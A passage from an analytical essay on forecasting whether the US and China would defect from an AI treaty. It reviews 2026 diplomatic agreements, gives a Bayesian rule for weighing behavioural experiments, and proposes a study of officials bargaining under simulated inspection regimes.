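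After a summit in Washington a few days later, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to go further and discuss slowing AI development.

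On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

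Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It also reports that the Commerce Department had moved that week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

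None of the announced agreements limits how either country trains AI. They show that the two governments can agree on something, but an incident channel requires little of them. If governments that would honour a serious limit differed from those that wouldn't as much as the generous players differed from the selfish ones in the Tokyo experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, agreeing to an incident channel would lower a forecast of defection from 70% to 65%. Keeping a promise that required a sacrifice would lower it to 41%. The chip restrictions are a reason to raise the forecast, but they don't break an AI agreement, because Washington never offered to lift them as part of the incident proposal.

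### Which premises behavioural evidence can touch

A prediction of defection rests on assumptions about payoffs, the rival, monitoring and the time horizon. Experiments on people can test some of these assumptions much better than others.

| Kind of premise | Example | What experiments on people can add |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | A lead of a few months becomes permanent | Very little about the lead itself |
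| Beliefs about the rival | The other side will race whatever we do | How promises, past moves and misreadings change trust |
| Monitoring | A secret breakout would go unnoticed | How people behave when detection is slow, but not how slow it would be |
| Horizon | The loser can never retaliate | How people behave when that is true, but not whether it is |

Engineers and military analysts have to judge whether a lead would last. If it would, and the risk of catastrophe is below the threshold, each government does better by racing even if it trusts the other completely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that both conditions hold, and is certain of defection if they do. No experiment on trust should lower that forecaster's estimate of the probability of defection below 40%.

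Salib's premise is partly an exception because it involves people's readiness to refuse a lopsided deal, as well as the technical question of whether second place would be permanent. In the ultimatum game, American elites held out for more than students did. Behavioural research also gives a reason to question his reliance on a threat. If prospect theory holds for leaders, as in Davis's example, threats work relatively badly on a government that already believes it is losing ground.

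Beliefs about monitoring can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and engineers can correct them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that need both countries' cooperation. Once inspectors can say how quickly a method would expose a secret training run, repeated games suggest how much the delay in detection matters.

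The horizon depends on individual leaders as well as on technology. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a forecaster who relies on the two men's rapport should count on it for about two years.

### A rule for updating

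A forecaster can treat a laboratory finding as evidence that may or may not apply to governments. Let t be the probability that it does. If it does, the finding has probability a if the governments are going to defect and b if they are not. If it does not transfer, the finding has the same probability, c, in both cases, so it says nothing about them. The likelihood ratio, meaning how probable the finding is if the forecast of defection is right divided by how probable it is if the forecast is wrong, is

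[ta + (1 − t)c] / [tb + (1 − t)c].

Multiplying the odds of defection by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecast of defection starts at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. An experiment then finds that players keep an agreement when inspections are quick. If this finding transfers to states, the probability of the finding is 0.3 if defection is coming and 0.6 if it is not. If it doesn't transfer, the probability is 0.45 either way.

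| Chance that the finding transfers (t) | Likelihood ratio | New forecast of defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 54% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 66% |
| 0 | 1 | 70% |

A low t also limits how much even a very strong finding can change the forecast. Suppose that a finding, if it transfers, would be impossible when defection is coming and 90% likely when it is not. With t at 0.25 and c still at 0.45, the forecast falls to 58%, the same as for the ordinary finding with t at 0.75. Recruiting ten times as many students makes the result for students more certain but does little to raise t. After a certain point, a researcher who wants to inform forecasts would do better to spend the money on recruiting a few dozen officials.

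Forecasters can estimate t by asking about each step between the experiment and the government. Perhaps there is an 80% chance that officials respond in the same direction as students, a 70% chance that a government then responds in the same direction as its officials, and a 60% chance that the effect survives much higher stakes and a slower pace. The product is about 0.34, and the forecast in the example falls to 65%. Each figure should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, since an effect that also appears among officials may be more likely to survive high stakes.

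Evidence should also change only the part of a forecast that it concerns. Suppose a 70% forecast of defection combines a 50% chance that at least one government refuses to sign with a 40% chance that, if both sign, at least one cheats (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). A finding that inspections halve the odds of cheating lowers the 40% to 25%, but the overall forecast falls only to 62.5%. Halving the odds for the whole 70% would lower it to 54%, but that assumes inspections also make governments more willing to sign, when they may well make them less willing.

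### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how far one clear finding should move a forecast of 70%. The ratios are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones, but the order is easier to defend.

| Kind of evidence | Likelihood ratio if the finding favours compliance | Forecast after a favourable finding | Forecast after an equally strong unfavourable one |
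|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot cooperation rates among students | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Games played by elites for themselves | 0.95 | 69% | 71% |
| Direction of an effect across many samples | 0.85 | 66% | 73% |
| Archival records of deliberations | 0.8 | 65% | 74% |
| Groups of officials under realistic monitoring | 0.6 | 58% | 80% |
| The same states' record under comparable agreements | 0.4 | 48% | 85% |

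Student cooperation rates should change the forecast least, because experimenters would find roughly the same rate whether the governments were about to cheat or to comply. Elite play should change it only slightly more. Elites' higher demands help predict refusal but are almost no help in predicting cheating, so they can affect only part of the forecast.

The direction of an effect deserves more weight when it recurs across experimental designs and countries, as the effect of a longer horizon has across designs. But the finding that quick detection reduces cheating should lower a forecast of defection only if the proposed treaty would detect cheating faster than the forecaster had assumed. If the draft treaty provides for annual inspections and the forecaster had already assumed them, the finding gives no reason to change the forecast.

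Archives record what officials said before governments acted, so forecasters who use them don't have to infer how states will behave from how individuals behave in laboratory games. They are most useful when the forecaster learns which officials will take part. The best archival study covers only the United States, so it deserves less weight in a forecast about China.

An experiment in which groups of officials bargain under realistic inspections would combine the right people, a collective decision and the act in question. It ranks above the archives because an experimenter can change the monitoring and hold everything else constant. The ratio of 0.6 comes from the example with t at 0.75, a value that may be generous for a game in which nobody's country is at risk.

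A state's own record requires the least extrapolation, since only the subject and the period differ. But a good record justifies a ratio as low as 0.4 only if the earlier agreement was hard to keep and outsiders could see whether the state kept it. A perfect record under a treaty that was easy to keep belongs near the top of the table, with a ratio close to 1.

The closest precedent between the United States and China for a limit on AI may be their 2015 agreement not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Such hacking resembles a covert training run because it is secret and hard to attribute. But the agreement had no inspections, so it is better evidence about an AI limit without inspections than about one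 with them.

A forecaster should not simply multiply all these ratios together, because doing so could count the same evidence twice. If all six kinds of evidence were favourable, multiplying the ratios would lower the forecast from 70% to 27%. But quick detection might reduce cheating among students, among officials and in treaty records for the same reason, and the second and third findings would then partly repeat the first. Any finding used to set the original 70% has also already been counted.

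### Findings that raise the forecast

People who cite behavioural research on AI treaties often use it to argue for optimism, because players cooperate more than selfish players would. Several findings support pessimism instead, and the rule applies to them in the same way. If we swap the two probabilities in the example, so that the finding is twice as likely when defection is coming, the forecast rises from 70% to 82% with t at 1 and to 73% with t at 0.25.

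In the AI race experiment, players tended to choose Unsafe after a rival did. That should raise the forecast of defection for a government whose rival has just openly abandoned restraint, and lower it slightly for one whose rival has just shown restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players who opened with Unsafe were more likely to choose it later, although the evidence for this weakens in their fullest model, so early conduct under an agreement may deserve extra attention.

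A forecaster should also raise the estimate on learning that:

- inspectors would need years to notice a breach;
- a leader believes that one hidden training run could end the rivalry for good, since players who could eliminate each other fought more when the future mattered more;
- the terms leave one side visibly behind, which makes refusal more likely;
- nobody can say how much capability is too much, because groups that didn't know the threshold for disaster mostly failed to avoid it.

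Some evidence can raise or lower the forecast of defection, depending on the forecaster's other beliefs. A government's statement that AI is decisive for national power raises the forecast if it refers to what a country would gain by leading in AI. The statement could lower the forecast if the government adds that losing control of AI would destroy that power. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, employees of rival AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. This suggests that many people close to the technology see a danger both sides share, but it is weak evidence about governments because the signatories would not decide whether to trust China.

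### A study that could move a sceptic

Nobody has put groups of officials from rival states under realistic monitoring and watched whether they cheat. A useful experiment of this kind would need about 240 current or recently retired officials from defence, intelligence, foreign and science ministries, only slightly more than the 214 experts whom Lamparth and colleagues recruited. They would form 48 teams of five, half of them American and half Chinese. Serving Chinese officials would probably not take part, but retired ones who attend unofficial dialogues might. If only Americans took part, the result should change only forecasts about the United States.

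One member of each team would act as head of government and decide after hearing the others. That leader and one minister would both have to sign off on a covert training run, so a breach would require some collusion but not everyone's consent. Each team's earnings would go to a public hospital in its own country, and leaders would have to defend their record afterwards before a panel of former ministers. The officials would be acting for and answering to other people, unlike the elites in the ultimatum game.

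The agreement in the game could borrow its terms from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft limits the number of computing operations used in AI training and verifies compliance by tracking AI chips. In the game, inspectors would expose a covert training run after one round under fast monitoring and after four rounds under slow monitoring. Each round would represent six months, with a 90% chance that another round follows. Each team would play the game four times against different opponents, twice under each kind of monitoring, in random order.

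The payoffs should give the teams a real reason to cheat under slow monitoring. Suppose they are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each round of undetected cheating has a 5% chance of producing a decisive lead. That lead ends the rival's ability to retaliate and gives the cheater 10 points in every later round. If the rival complies until it learns of the breach and then retaliates for good, cheating is worth about 18 points under fast monitoring and 36 under slow monitoring, compared with 30 for complying. A team that calculates well and trusts its rival should therefore cheat only under slow monitoring, while a team driven by fear or ambition might cheat under both.

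Before the first session, the researchers would register the prediction that teams secretly break fewer agreements under fast monitoring. With 96 team decisions under each kind of monitoring, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of secret breaches from 50% to 30% if the decisions were independent. The analysis would have to allow for the fact that decisions by the same team, or by two teams that played each other, are not fully independent. The researchers would also have students play the same game alone. If fast monitoring changed the behavior of officials and students in the same direction, forecasters could raise t for the many experiments that have used only students. If it changed their behavior in opposite directions, they should lower t for all of those experiments, including those with encouraging results.

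Sceptics should write down their own values for a, b, c and t before seeing the data. With the values in the example and t at 0.75, the predicted result would lower a forecast of defection from 70% to 58%. If that result did not appear, the forecast would have to rise to 78%, because the result has a 40.5% chance of appearing and the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70%. A treaty advocate who would accept the first result but dismiss the second as an artefact of the game is not using this rule, and neither is a sceptic who would do the reverse. Someone who would not change their forecast in either case has set t at zero and should stop citing any laboratory evidence, including the experiments in which people cheat.
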